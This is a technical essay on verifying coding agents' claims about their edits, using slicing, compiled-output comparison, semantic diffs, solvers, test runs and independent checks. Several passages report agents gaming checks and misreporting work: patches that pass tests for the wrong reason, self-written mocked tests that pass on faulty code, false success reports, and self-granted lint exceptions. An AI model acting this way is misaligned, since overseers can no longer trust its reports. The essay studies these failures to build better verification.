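If `ready` starts out false, this program never reaches the network call. Suppose an agent deletes the loop and correctly reports that requests now go through. The deleted loop assigns nothing and the call comes after it, so the usual definitions give no dependence between them, and the check would raise a false alarm.

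Weiser deliberately required a slice to match the original program only on inputs for which the original terminates. To guarantee a match on all inputs, a slicer would have to determine whether the code before a statement ever finishes, which is the halting problem and so unsolvable.

### Slices predicted by language models

Dependence graphs take effort to build and need separate tools for each language, so some researchers have language models predict slices directly from the source code. *SLICEMATE* (Chang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses three agents based on GPT-4o. One proposes a slice, another looks for missing or unnecessary lines, and a third makes corrections. To test the system, the researchers had people mark the correct slices for 2,000 short programs and 200 cases from real projects.

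| Test programs | Precision | Recall | Slices entirely correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short Python programs | 97.5% | 95.2% | 69.3% |
| Real Python projects | 93.1% | 68.9% | 2.0% |
| Short Java programs | 94.8% | 94.4% | 54.1% |
| Real Java projects | 89.6% | 67.5% | 6.0% |

Precision and recall here count the statements in each slice. The short programs had about 30 lines, while the real ones averaged 2,106 statements.

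*SLICEFORMER* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a much smaller model and let it write only words and symbols from the original program. A second rule drops candidates whose structure stops growing more similar to the original. The model reproduced 92.2% of Java slices and 83.2% of Python slices exactly. GPT-5, prompted to reason step by step but not trained for the task, reproduced 14% and 13%.

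These scores come from programs of about 19 lines in Java and 26 in Python, so they don't show how the model would do on a real project. The answers counted as correct came from conventional slicing tools, not people, so the scores measure how well the model matches those tools' output, including their mistakes. Both studies used language models that newer ones have surpassed, and current models may do better.

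Recall matters most when checking an agent's edit, because the alarm is raised when a line is missing from the slice. On real Python projects, SliceMate left out about 31% of the statements that belonged in the slice. If working edits were as likely to be left out as other statements, about three in ten would cause a false alarm. The restrictions used by He and colleagues prevent a model from inventing code, but not from leaving out a relevant line.

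Conventional slicers make this kind of error too. On the real Java projects, the two dedicated Java slicers that Chang and colleagues tested had recalls of only 36.7% and 39.8%. This may be partly because the people who labeled the correct slices included lines such as imports, which slicing tools often leave out. The tools also had trouble with dependences that crossed functions and files.

A graph-based slicer leaves out a line because it followed every arrow and none led there. The omission is wrong only if the graph lacks an arrow, and a developer can check for the usual causes, such as a function name stored in a string. A language model may leave out a line because nothing connects the line to the output or because the model missed the connection. The slice looks the same in both cases, so a developer can't tell which happened, even if the model's average accuracy is high.

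A model's prediction that a path exists is easier to trust than a prediction that none does, because other tools can check the path. If a model predicts that a value passes through three functions to the network call, data-flow analysis can confirm each step. Where the graph lacks an arrow, a test run can show whether the framework calls the predicted function. A confirmed path can justify dismissing a false alarm, whichever model predicted the path.

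## Comparing the program before and after the change

Slicing passes case E even though the wait is still 5 seconds. A check must compare what the old and new versions compute to catch this, either by analysing both or by running both.

### Text and syntax trees

A text diff takes almost no time and settles case A, but it also reports differences that can't matter, such as a new comment or a blank line. A syntax tree leaves these out because it records only the structure of the code. In the tree, `timeout = LIMIT` is an assignment with one name on the left and another on the right, regardless of spacing. Python's standard library includes a parser that builds such trees and drops comments. If an agent reports a fix and the old and new trees are identical, the agent changed only comments or layout, and the check can raise an alarm.

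Two trees still differ if somebody renames a variable or writes `1 + n` instead of `n + 1`. They also differ in every case from B to F, so comparing them adds little beyond the text diff.

### Compiled output

A compiler for a language such as C simplifies the program as it produces machine code. It deletes assignments whose values are never used and does whatever arithmetic it can in advance. Two versions that look different can therefore compile to the same machine code, in which case they behave the same way.

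Constant propagation is the simplification that exposes case E. It moves forwards through the control-flow graph and records, for each variable, either one known value or "may vary". Where two paths meet, it keeps a value only if both paths agree on it. In the running example, nothing reassigns `LIMIT`, so the analysis goes as follows:

| Step | Old version | Case E |
|---|---|---|
| `LIMIT = 5` | `LIMIT` is 5 | `LIMIT` is 5 |
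| Assignment to `timeout` | `timeout` is 5 | min(30, 5) is 5, so `timeout` is 5 |
| Network call | `netlib.get(url, timeout=5)` | `netlib.get(url, timeout=5)` |

Python's compiler does very little of this, so a checker for Python would have to run its own constant propagation. In a C version of the program, comparing the machine code would be enough. That comparison would also catch case C, because the compiler deletes the overwritten 30. It would catch case B if the new function is private to its file, because compilers drop private functions that nothing calls. It would miss case D, because the compiler has to keep a log line that prints something, so the machine code changes even though the wait stays the same.

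*Trivial Compiler Equivalence* (Papadakis, Jia and colleagues, 2015) measured how well the comparison works on mutants, which are copies of a program with one small deliberate change, such as `<` replaced by `<=`. Testers use mutants to check whether a test suite catches faults, but some mutants are equivalent to the original: they behave the same on every input, so no test can expose them. To find these, the researchers compiled each mutant and compared its machine code with the original's. On 18 small and medium-sized programs, this found about 30% of the 990 equivalent mutants that people had already identified by hand. On six large open-source programs, it classed more than 7% of all mutants as equivalent. Papadakis and colleagues suggest that developers could run the same check after every edit.

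At a detection rate of 30%, the check misses most of an agent's inert edits, but its alarms are very reliable. The rate may be even lower for agents, because they make larger edits than mutation tools do, and a single added log line is enough to change the output. But people also make mistakes when they judge equivalence by reading. In a 1980 study cited by Papadakis and colleagues, testers examined 50 mutants, half of them equivalent, and misjudged about one in five.

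Identical machine code can also disprove claims that can't be stated in terms of slicing. If an agent reports that it made a program faster but the compiled program is the same as before, the report is false.

Different machine code proves much less, because compilers miss many simplifications. In *Various missed optimizations for dead code elimination*, a thread in the bug tracker of the C compiler GCC, Biener (2021) shows a short program that calls a function only if the variable `a` is not zero. The variable starts at zero and nothing sets it, so the call never runs. GCC removes the call at a low optimisation level but keeps it at a higher one.

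An edit that doesn't change a program's behaviour can stop the compiler from making the simplification that would have revealed this. *Finding Missed Code Size Optimizations in Compilers using LLMs* (2025) describes a loop that GCC reduces to a constant. Adding two conditions that don't affect the result makes GCC keep the loop, although an older version of GCC could still remove it. A checker can catch more of these edits by compiling the program from before and after the change at several optimisation levels and flagging the edit if the outputs match at any level.

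The compiler can also examine one branch at a time. *Finding Missed Optimizations through the Lens of Dead Code Elimination* (2022) introduces a method that puts a marker in each block of a program and checks which markers survive compilation. The method found blocks that cannot run but that GCC and LLVM, another widely used compiler, fail to remove. It led to 84 bug reports, 62 of which the compilers' developers had confirmed or fixed by publication.

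A checker could instead use markers to look for new code that can't run. Suppose an agent working on the C version puts the new timeout under `if (LIMIT > 60)`. The checker adds a call to an external function in that branch and compiles the program. If the call is missing from the compiled output, the compiler has proved that the branch can't run. If the call is still there, the branch may or may not be able to run. Unlike a comparison of the whole output, this test still works if the agent has also added a log line elsewhere.

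### Comparing the values that each statement computes

*Identifying the Semantic and Textual Differences Between Two Versions of a Program* (Horwitz, 1990) compares programs statement by statement. A statement has a semantic change if it is new, or if it might produce a different sequence of values from the matching statement in the old version. These values are what an assignment stores, whether a condition is true or false, or what an output statement prints. If only the wording differs, the change is textual.

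Here is Horwitz's example in Python:

```python
x = 0
if p:
    x = 1
y = x
print(y)
```

- If somebody replaces `x = 1` with `x = 2`, three statements change semantically: the edited line, `y = x` and `print(y)`. A text diff reports only the edited line.
- If somebody moves `x = 0` into an `else` branch, only that line changes semantically, because it no longer runs when `p` is true. The value of `y` is the same as before. A forward slice from the moved line would contain `y = x` and `print(y)`, so a slicing check would pass a claim that the edit changed the printed value.
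- If somebody renames `x` to `a` throughout, every change is textual.

The method sorts the statements of both versions into groups whose members behave in the same way:

1. Put statements that perform the same operation into the same group.
2. Split a group if some of its members take their values from different groups. Repeat until nothing more splits.
3. Split the groups again in the same way, this time using control dependence, so that statements that run under different conditions end up apart.
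4. For each statement in the new version, check whether its old counterpart is in the same group.

When `x = 0` moves into the `else` branch, `y = x` still receives a 1 from one side of the `if` and a 0 from the other, so step 2 leaves `y = x` grouped with its old counterpart. Step 3 separates the two copies of `x = 0`, but it doesn't follow values, so the two copies of `y = x` stay together.

The method puts two statements in the same final group only if they are certain to behave alike, so it may report a change that isn't real, but it never misses a real one of the kind it models. To test an agent's claim, the check should look at the promised output rather than the edit, because every added statement counts as a semantic change. In case D, `wait = 30` and the `print` line are both new, but the network call stays in its old group, so the check raises an alarm. In case E, the method puts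 `min(30, LIMIT)` and `LIMIT` in different groups because they are different operations, so the edit passes unless constant propagation has already reduced both to 5.

Horwitz designed the method for a small language with simple variables, conditions, loops and output but no functions, so it would have to be extended to handle `fetch`. The method also requires matching old statements to new ones. Horwitz's simplest solution is an editor that gives each statement a permanent tag, but an agent that rewrites a whole file loses the tags. Without them, finding the best match under Horwitz's preferred measure is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast for every program.

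Like slicing, the method raises a false alarm when an agent deletes a loop that used to wait forever. The loop kept the old version from producing any values at the network call. Horwitz's definition accepts an empty sequence as the beginning of any other, so the method counts the call as unchanged.

### Asking a solver for a difference

If `LIMIT` comes from a settings file, constant propagation records only that it may vary. A solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of conditions or proves that there are none, can still work with it. Symbolic execution produces these conditions by running the program with symbols in place of unknown inputs, following both sides of each branch, and recording what must be true for each path.

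Let L be the unknown limit. The old timeout is L. In case E, the new timeout is L if L is at most 30, and 30 otherwise. The two versions differ if some value of L satisfies

$$(L \le 30 \,\wedge\, L \ne L) \;\vee\; (L > 30 \,\wedge\, 30 \ne L).$$

No limit satisfies the left half, but any limit above 30 satisfies the right half, so the solver might return 31. The edit therefore shortens the wait for users with a limit above 30 and never lengthens it for anyone. If the program rejects limits above 20, the checker can add the condition L ≤ 20. The solver then finds no solution, which proves that the edit has no effect for any permitted setting.

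A solver can also test the claim itself. "Requests now wait 30 seconds" is false if any permitted value of L leads to a different wait, and L = 5 does. The same check catches case F if the solver's input specifies that `netlib` counts in milliseconds. A proof shows that the property holds for every permitted value, while a value such as 5 or 31 gives a developer a specific case to run.

The table shows how each comparison treats the six cases. It assumes a fixed `LIMIT`, a private function in case B, and a version of Horwitz's method that handles functions.

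| Comparison | Raises an alarm | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| Text or syntax tree | A | B, C, D, E, F |
| Machine code of a C version | A, B, C, E | D, F |
| Horwitz's method, at the network call | A, B, C, D | E, F |
| Horwitz's method after constant propagation | A, B, C, D, E | F |
| Solver: "can the timeout differ from before?" | A, B, C, D, E | F |
| Solver: "can the wait differ from 30 seconds?" | all six | none |

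The stronger comparisons are much harder to apply to real software. A loop can create an unlimited number of paths, and a solver can't analyse a library without its source code. Papadakis and colleagues list an early solver-based method that found 47% of equivalent mutants on average, but the largest program in that study had 29 lines. In a similar study in 2012, the largest had 380. Solvers have improved since then, and a checker doesn't have to analyse the whole program. If both versions make the same outside call with the same arguments, the checker can assume the same result and focus on the code around the edit. Language models can also judge whether two pieces of code are equivalent, though without a proof.

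### When the agent says that nothing changed

A refactoring reorganises code without changing what it does. If an agent reports that "this refactoring changes nothing", a proof that the two versions are equivalent supports the claim, and a single run with a different result refutes it. If slicing finds a path but the change has no real effect, the result is a false alarm for this claim instead of a miss. For example, if the agent renames `timeout` to `wait` throughout `fetch`, the renamed lines still lead to the network call, so slicing finds a path and wrongly suggests that the agent's claim is false.

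Comparing compiled output works well for checking that renaming local variables did not change a program's behavior, because those names normally disappear in machine code. It can also confirm that moving a few lines into a helper function was harmless, if the compiler copies the helper's code back to where it is called. The comparison should ignore debugging information, which records names and line numbers.

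Checking a claim that an edit "changes nothing" also requires comparing more kinds of output than checking a fix does. The claim covers log lines and error messages as well as the timeout, so the new log line in case D would make it false.

Some agents are supposed to leave the code alone and add only text that doesn't run. *DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026) checks that they do so in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. Programmers write annotations that help the verifier but don't affect what the program does, such as a condition that must hold on every pass through a loop. Language models usually output the whole program again when they add annotations, so they can alter the code too. In one example, a model changed `b := a+1` to `b := a`, so a successful proof would have been about a different program.

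DafnyPro uses Dafny's own parser to remove the annotations from the model's version, and requires the rest to be identical to the original. It rejects even `b := 1+a`, which does the same thing as the original line. That is reasonable because the model wasn't allowed to change the line, and a rejection uses up only one of its ten attempts. Banerjee and colleagues also used the parser to repair 70 of the 782 programs in an existing benchmark that no longer compiled after cruder methods had removed their annotations. They tested DafnyPro with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are old models now, but the comparison works the same way whichever model wrote the annotations.

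For Python, comparing syntax trees can test the claim that an agent added only comments. Python mostly ignores type hints, which state what kind of value a variable should hold, but some libraries read them while the program runs and reject data that doesn't fit. Removing the hints before the comparison could therefore hide a change in the program's behavior.

### Running both versions

A coverage tool records which lines run during a set of tests. If the tests never run a changed line, their passing is no evidence about that line. In case B, the body of `fetch_patiently` stays uncovered unless a test calls the function. In cases C to F, a test of `fetch` covers every changed line, so coverage can't show anything beyond the second rung of the ladder.

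Tracing records values as well. These lines, added before the program calls `main`, print every timeout that reaches the library:

```python
real_get = netlib.get

def traced_get(url, timeout):
    print("timeout received:", timeout)
    return real_get(url, timeout=timeout)

netlib.get = traced_get
```

The trace prints 5 in cases A to E, and 30 for both the correct edit and case F. To tell those two apart, somebody has to run the program against a server that never responds and measure how long it waits.

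*Unsupervised Tool Evolution for Coding Agents in Data-Lake Analytics* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes TEAL, a system that uses a trace to decide whether to keep new code. In TEAL, language models write small tools for an agent that answers questions about large collections of files. A tool can pass its own tests and still make no difference because the agent doesn't call it. TEAL therefore reruns the agent on the questions that prompted the new tool. The agent must call the tool, it must still finish without many extra steps, and if its answer changes, the trace must not support the old answer over the new one. TEAL keeps the tool if at least one rerun passes all three checks. If the agent doesn't call the tool, TEAL first rewrites the instructions for using it and tries again. In the experiments, selecting tools this way worked about as well as selecting them with the correct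 answers, although the third check depends on a language model's judgement.

A revert test runs the same tests with the change and without it. If they pass with the change and fail without it, the change has an effect and the tests detect it. If they pass both times, the change may be inert or the tests may not check what it does. For example, a test that runs a method without checking any of its results can still pass after a developer deletes the method's whole body.

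Judging by Goel, Steenhoek and Hu's experiment, if a check raised an alarm whenever an edit left a test's result unchanged, about nine in ten of its alarms would be false. An unchanged result is more informative if the checker runs both versions on many generated inputs, as some do for GPU kernels (small programs for graphics processors).

The result of a comparison can depend on the program's starting state as well as its input. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) gives an example from zstd, a compression library. A fix was supposed to stop the library from requesting extra memory while it decoded data. The old version requested four bytes when it decoded an empty piece of data for the first time. After a warm-up, neither version requested any, so a comparison made then would have found no difference even though the fix works.

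Undoing an edit piece by piece can show what each part does. In another of Gao's cases, an agent working on pytest, a tool that runs tests for Python programs, deleted the return value of a function next to the one it needed to fix. Pytest uses that function when it starts, so it crashed before running any tests, which left it unclear whether the requested fix worked. Gao restored only the return value, and the tests ran again. Three control tests passed, but the test of the requested fix failed, so the edit hadn't fixed the original problem either.

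### A test that passed for the wrong reason

Gao's clearest example is a patch to Django, a framework for building websites. Programs often collect text in a buffer before sending it on, and calling `flush()` sends the text at once. Django's output wrapper had a `flush()` that didn't pass the call on to the underlying output, and the task was to make it do so.

The official test wrote "Working...", called `flush()`, wrote "OK", and checked whether anything had called the underlying `flush()`. A patch by Qwen3-Coder-30B passed even though the wrapper's own `flush()` still had no effect. The model had added a call to the underlying `flush()` inside `write()`, so the test's two writes triggered the calls it detected.

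Gao confirmed this by tracing where each call came from, and then made one change to the test so that, after the write, it cleared the record of earlier flushes before calling `flush()`. Qwen's patch failed the revised test. A second model, Devstral Small 2, had put the call in the right place, and its patch passed.

| Version | Official test | `flush()` after clearing the record | Output object that has no `flush()` |
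|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Fails | Fails | Works |
| Official fix | Passes | Passes | Works |
| Qwen's patch | Passes | Fails | Crashes |
| Devstral's patch | Passes | Passes | Works |

The last column shows that Qwen's patch also broke support for output objects that can write but have no `flush()` method. The original wrapper accepted these objects, but with the patch, every write to one causes an error.

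A revert test would have missed the fault, because the official test fails on the original code and passes on the patched code. The patch makes text written through the wrapper appear at once, which may be all that some users wanted, but it does this through a different operation from the one requested. A search of the call graph could have detected this, because no arrow leads from the wrapper's `flush()` to the underlying one.

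The official test was even weaker than this suggests. Gao removed the test's call to `flush()` and had the test write directly to the underlying output. With the official fix in place, the test still passed, apparently because Python flushes the wrapper when it disposes of it. When Gao kept the wrapper in memory until after the check, the test failed. A more reliable test would require the underlying flush to happen during the call to `flush()`, rather than at any point before the test ends.

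Gao's main experiments cover 118 repair attempts on 31 tasks, using two models that are small by current standards (30 and 24 billion parameters). The flush case is one patch for one issue, though Qwen wrote the same patch under two sets of instructions. Gao also designed many of the follow-up tests after reading the code. The study therefore shows how a passing test can mislead, but it can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

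### A repair that discarded its own instructions

Running the program can also reveal faults that dependence analysis can't. The missing database tables from Yang and colleagues are an example. This is a simplified version of the routine that discarded the SQL, with invented names:

```python
def create_tables(db, schema):
    for piece in schema.split(";"):
        piece = piece.strip()
        if piece and not piece.startswith("--"):
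            db.execute(piece)
```

In SQL, `--` starts a comment that runs to the end of the line. Skipping a piece that contains only a comment would be harmless, but in this schema each comment had an instruction below it.

The static checks find nothing wrong with the agent's edit. The new calls can run, the routine uses the schema, and a slice leads from each call to `db.execute`, which can create tables. The program runs every call that the agent added, so coverage of the changed lines is complete. The fault is in code that the agent didn't edit, and it depends on the text of the schema. Constant propagation could expose the fault only if it had that text and could compute the results of `split`, `strip` and `startswith`.

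Calling the routine on an empty database and then listing the tables exposes the failure in seconds, because there are no tables. A coverage report for the whole routine would also show that the `db.execute` line never runs, which is why the tables are missing. But the run has to use the project's real schema. If a developer wrote a short schema for the test and left out the comments, the routine would create its tables and the test would pass.

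### Tests that use stand-ins

A mock is a stand-in for something a program depends on, such as a database or a payment service. Mocks make tests fast and repeatable, but passing a test that uses a mock shows only that the program works with the mock. Suppose a test replaces `netlib.get` with a mock and checks that it receives a timeout of 30. The test would expose cases B to E, but it would pass case F because the mock never waits and doesn't interpret the 30 in any unit of time. The plugin that hung in Yang and colleagues' study had passed a test of this kind.

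Agents often use mocks. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, examined more than 1.2 million commits (saved sets of changes) from 2025 in 2,168 projects. Among commits that changed tests, 36% of those by agents added mocks, compared with 26% of the others. Hora and Robbes identified mocks by looking for words such as "mock", "stub" and "fake" in the names of variables and functions, and this method was correct in 94 of 100 commits they checked by hand. The higher rate for agents doesn't show that they use too many mocks, because agents and people may work on different kinds of code.

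How closely mocks match the real dependencies matters more than how many mocks there are. In *Executable but Unfaithful* (Ning, Dong and colleagues, 2026), six language models and three coding agents filled in the missing mocks in 165 sets of tests. The agents, which could run the tests and revise their work, produced Java tests that ran and passed much more often than those of the models alone, but their mocks were no closer to the reference versions and no better at exposing faults. Giving the agents more time had the same limited benefit. An agent can keep adjusting a mock until the test passes, so a pass is weak evidence of how the real dependency behaves.

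A good mock can reveal an effect that doesn't show in the final result. Ning and colleagues describe a payment function that may try up to three times if the bank's server doesn't answer. In the test, a mock bank fails to answer the first request and accepts the second. A faulty version of the function sends a third request anyway. The correct and faulty versions both report a successful payment, so a test of the result can't distinguish them. But the mock counts the requests, and a test that requires exactly two fails on the faulty version.

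Running an agent's new test on the old code is an easy way to check whether the test can detect the fix. Gao searched 2,283 agent patches for test scripts that replaced real parts of the program with stand-ins, and examined five of these scripts in detail. All five passed on the agent's patch, the correct fix and the original faulty code. Tests against the real components passed only with the correct fix. In two of the five cases, the agent submitted its patch after its script passed.

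## Independence: who turns the claim into a check

The agents that wrote Gao's five test scripts also chose the stand-ins, so they controlled everything that the results depended on. Four questions show how independent a check is of the agent whose work it judges:

- Who wrote the analyser?
- Who chose its settings and exceptions?
- Who translated the claim into a query, meaning the exact question that the analyser answers?
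- Does the verdict rest on the code and its behaviour, or on the agent's own account of them?

A check is agent-independent if the agent had no part in any of the four. Many checks are only partly independent. For example, a public dead-code tool has an independent author, but the agent may be able to edit its settings file.

An advantage of program analysis is that claims about a change can't influence its verdict. The parser discards comments such as `# requests now wait 30 seconds` when it builds the syntax tree, and the analyser never receives the agent's work report. But if somebody gives the analyser the wrong query, it will answer that query correctly and still pass a change that has no effect.

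### Settings and exceptions

Static tools produce many warnings that developers don't want to act on, so most tools let people suppress a warning or raise a limit. *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* (2026), an article on the software author Martin Fowler's website, describes letting the agent do this. The writer rebuilt an internal dashboard with coding agents, which received feedback from ESLint, a checker for JavaScript and TypeScript. Custom messages let the agent suppress certain warnings if it wrote down a reason, or slightly raise a limit, such as the maximum length of a file, if restructuring the code seemed unnecessary or impossible.

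The agent often raised the limit on cyclomatic complexity, which measures how many separate paths run through a function. When the writer pressed it, it suggested good ways to simplify the code. Complexity was the only rule the agent treated this way, and the writer later noticed that this rule had no custom message saying that increases should be rare. The agent's exceptions were also a good place to start a code review. These observations come from one project and don't include counts.

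A wrong exception does more harm in a check of an agent's claim than in a style check, because it can decide the result. In case B, a dead-code tool flags `fetch_patiently`. The agent could remove the alarm by adding the function to the tool's list of exceptions, with a plausible and possibly true reason such as "called by a plugin". It is safer to load the settings from before the agent's edits and show the user every exception the agent proposes, along with the alarm it would remove.

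### One claim, three queries

To check that "requests now wait 30 seconds", somebody has to decide what the analyser should look for. Here are three possible queries, from weakest to strongest:

| Query | Raises an alarm | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| Did the body of `fetch` change? | A, B | C, D, E, F |
| Can a changed line affect the timeout of a network call that `main` can reach? | A, B, C, D | E, F |
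| For every permitted `LIMIT`, does a request give up after 30 seconds if the server never answers? | all six | none |

The correct edit passes all three queries. Comparing syntax trees can answer the weakest query, and slicing with the timeout as the criterion can answer the middle one. The strongest query requires either a solver with a description of `netlib` or a timed run for each setting.

In case C, the body of `fetch` changes, so the edit passes the weakest query even though the wait is still 5 seconds. The analyser worked correctly, but it was a mistake to treat a changed function as evidence of a longer wait.

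Stronger queries need facts that the claim doesn't contain. For the middle query, the translator has to know where the program starts. For the strongest, the translator also has to know the library's unit of time and the permitted limits, and has to decide what the agent meant. For example, the translator must decide whether the 30 seconds cover each attempt or all of them if the library retries three times, and whether quick health checks that the program sends to its own server count as requests. A query that requires 30 seconds for every network call would raise a false alarm if the edit correctly left a 2-second health check unchanged.

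### Who should translate the claim

The person who made the request knows best what they wanted, and can write the query before the agent starts work, so that the agent's report can't influence it. But writing it takes time, and people often delegate tasks to an agent to save time.

Fixed templates require less computation. The tool NoWreck has 15 of them for claims about code structure, such as "this function was added", "this function's body changed" and "this function now calls that one". It parses the code from before and after the edit and lists the structural changes. Without using a language model, it then marks each claim as confirmed, contradicted or unverifiable. It also lists changes that the claims don't cover.

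None of the templates covers how long a request waits. The nearest is a claim that the body of `fetch` changed. This is the weakest query in the table, so NoWreck would confirm it in cases C to F. In case B, it would confirm that the agent added `fetch_patiently`. Both verdicts are correct, and NoWreck's documentation states that it verifies structure, not behaviour. The 30-second wait is left out earlier, when somebody translates a sentence about waiting into a claim about a function's body. In one of NoWreck's modes, the model that proposes the edit also does this translation. The documentation calls this mode independent because the evidence comes from comparing the two versions of the code, but the model still chooses the query.

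Templates can also raise false alarms. Kawazoe, in *I shipped a regex to catch AI agents*, describes a check built after an agent had submitted a test without the code it was meant to test, and reported success. The check extracted every file name from the ticket, which is the written description of the task, and raised an alarm if the agent's changes left any of those files out. It caught a real omission early on, and then the problems began:

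- About half of the tickets named no files, so the check had to skip them.
- Some tickets named files only as background, under headings such as "References". The check demanded changes to those files too. Kawazoe excluded such headings by name, in English and Japanese, but colleagues kept using new ones.
- While confirming that a task was already done, an agent ran a command that rewrote a lockfile, a list of exact library versions. The system saved the new lockfile as a change, and the check complained that the file named in the ticket was missing.

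Kawazoe fixed the lockfile problem by skipping the check whenever the agent printed a marker meaning "already done". This made the check depend on the agent's own report, even though the check existed because Kawazoe didn't trust such reports. After about six months, Kawazoe deleted the check and its roughly 280 tests.

Only the commands attached to each ticket remained. These are mostly tests and type checks, and they must succeed before the task counts as done. Kawazoe calls this strictly stronger than comparing file names, which is true only if the commands exercise the promised behaviour. If every server in the test suite answers immediately, the tests would pass both case C and the correct edit.

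A second language model can translate claims that fit no template, but the queries it writes can look right and still test nothing. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) gives an example from mathematics, where models translate statements into a formal language that a computer can check. One safeguard is to translate the formal version back into ordinary language and compare it with the original. A formal statement about the zeros of the Fresnel functions passed this test even though two of its assumptions contradicted each other. Any conclusion follows from contradictory assumptions, so a proof of the formal statement would not show that the original was true.

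The same thing can happen with timeouts. Suppose the model writes the strongest query and assumes both that `LIMIT` is at most 20, which it found in the settings file, and that `LIMIT` is at least 30, which it inferred from the claim. No number satisfies both, so a solver finds no counterexample and the claim passes whatever the code does. *Beyond LLM Judge* detects this by replacing the conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and trying the proof again. If the proof still succeeds, it didn't depend on the conclusion. Here, we could test an arbitrary claim, such as that requests wait 7 seconds, and if that passes too, the query is broken.

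If the agent translates its own claim, any misunderstanding affects both the code and the query. An agent that wrongly believes `netlib` counts in seconds will write 30 in the program and give the solver the same wrong unit, so case F will pass. The agent can also settle for a query that its edit already satisfies. Having a fresh copy of the same model translate the claim removes only part of the problem. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) summarises a 2025 experiment in which tests written by language models mirrored the error patterns of the model that wrote them, while human errors were much more varied.

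### Accepted proofs that say little

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured how often a formal proof is about the intended property. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to rerun a published method in which a language model writes a program in Dafny, the verifier checks it, and a tool converts it to Python. In Dafny, an `ensures` clause states what must be true when a method finishes, so it serves as the query.

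On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks, the verifier accepted 99.1% of 1,640 attempts. These accepted programs divide as follows:

| What the program asked the verifier to prove about its result | Share |
|---|---|
| No `ensures` clause | 94.7% |
| An `ensures` clause that doesn't refer to the separate specification | 3.4% |
| An `ensures` clause that refers to the specification | 1.9% |

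On two other benchmarks, the last figure was 2.7% and 2.3%. Without an `ensures` clause, the verifier still proves some things, such as that the program terminates, but nothing general about whether the answer is right. A weak clause adds little. If a method should return the largest number in a list but the clause requires only that the result isn't negative, the verifier will accept a method that always returns 0, even for the list 5, 3, 7.

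Programs outside the 1.9% could still be correct, and 92.6% of all attempts passed the benchmark's basic tests. A good condition written directly into the method doesn't count, because it doesn't refer to the specification. The examples in the published prompt also had no `ensures` clauses, and the model may have copied them. But the 99.1% is almost no evidence that the programs do what the tasks asked.

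Looking for the reference takes less than 10 milliseconds per component, and Vempaty and colleagues built this check into their own system. Still, 11.5% of its fully verified programs on one benchmark and 14.8% on another failed hidden tests. The conversion to Rust or the tests themselves may have caused some of these failures, but a specification that is too weak would also let verified programs fail.

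A deeper test turns the condition into a small program and runs it on outputs known to be right or wrong. For example, the condition "not negative" fails because it accepts the wrong output 0 for the list 5, 3, 7. Of 1,316 programs that passed both the verifier and the hidden tests, only 535 (40.7%) also passed this test and the accompanying checks.

We can test a query about an agent's claim the same way, by running it on the correct edit and on deliberately broken ones such as cases C and D. The weakest query in the table accepts all three edits, so it can't be measuring the wait. The middle query would wrongly accept an edit that changed the 30 to 31, because it would still find a path to the timeout.

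In formal verification, the underlying problem is called vacuity. *LASA* (2025) gives the textbook example that "every request is eventually followed by a grant" is true of a system in which nobody ever sends a request. *Bounded Loops* (2026) traces the first efficient method for detecting vacuity to 2001. It says that commercial verification tools now look for vacuity routinely, but that the hand-written checks around coding agents have no equivalent.

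### A small checker for an untrusted author

An agent can do much of the work of verification without anyone having to trust it. Necula (1997), in *Proof-Carrying Code*, addresses the problem of running a program from an unknown source:

1. The recipient publishes a safety policy, for example that the program reads only certain parts of memory.
2. The author sends the program with a proof that it follows the policy.
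3. The recipient works out from the program and the policy exactly what needs proving.
4. A simple checker confirms that the proof proves it.

Finding a proof can be slow and difficult, but checking one is quick. If somebody tampers with the program or the proof, the check usually fails. If it still succeeds, the altered program is also safe.

The recipient has to trust only the policy and the checker. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* describes a version with fewer than 2,700 lines of trusted code, including the policy, short enough for a person to examine.

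In the running example, the agent would have to send a proof that, for every permitted limit, requests wait 30 seconds. If the trusted description of `netlib` gives the right unit, no valid proof exists in cases A to F, so none of them could pass. Somebody other than the agent has to supply the statement to prove.

That requirement is harder to meet here than in Necula's setting. One expert can write a memory policy once for all programs, but each claim in a work report needs its own statement. Proofs about ordinary Python programs are also hard to produce, so a rule that accepts only proven edits would reject many that work.

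Translation validation applies a similar idea to compilers. A checker compares each compiled program with its source code, instead of proving that the compiler is always right. Nobody has to write a separate specification, because the source code serves as one. This suits an agent's claim that a refactoring didn't change behavior, since the old version defines what the new one should do. It doesn't help with a claim of new behavior, such as "requests now wait 30 seconds", because the old version behaves differently.

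### When two checks make the same mistake

If no single check is reliable enough, we can use two and raise an alarm when either one does. An inert change then gets through only if both miss it. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often this happens. If the checks miss shares $m_1$ and $m_2$ of the inert changes, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, then

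$$P(\text{both miss}) = m_1 m_2 + \rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}.$$

Suppose one check misses 10% of inert changes and another misses 5%. If their misses are uncorrelated, 0.5% of inert changes get past both. At a correlation of 0.3, about 2.5% do. If the weaker check also misses everything the better one misses, 5% get past both, and the weaker check adds nothing.

Programs written by different people tend to fail together. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities write the same missile-defence program without discussing it. They ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs. On 1,255 of them, at least two versions failed, about ten times as many as expected from the individual failure rates if failures were independent. Some of the shared mistakes came from gaps in the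 students' understanding of geometry. For example, more than one student tested whether three points lay on a line by checking for an angle of zero, but forgot that 180 degrees also counts.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by coding agents, starting with 23 models and three programming languages. At least two programs failed on each of 429 inputs, compared with an expected 115 inputs. Many programs used the circle through three points where the task called for the smallest circle containing them. Changing the agent or the language didn't remove these shared faults.

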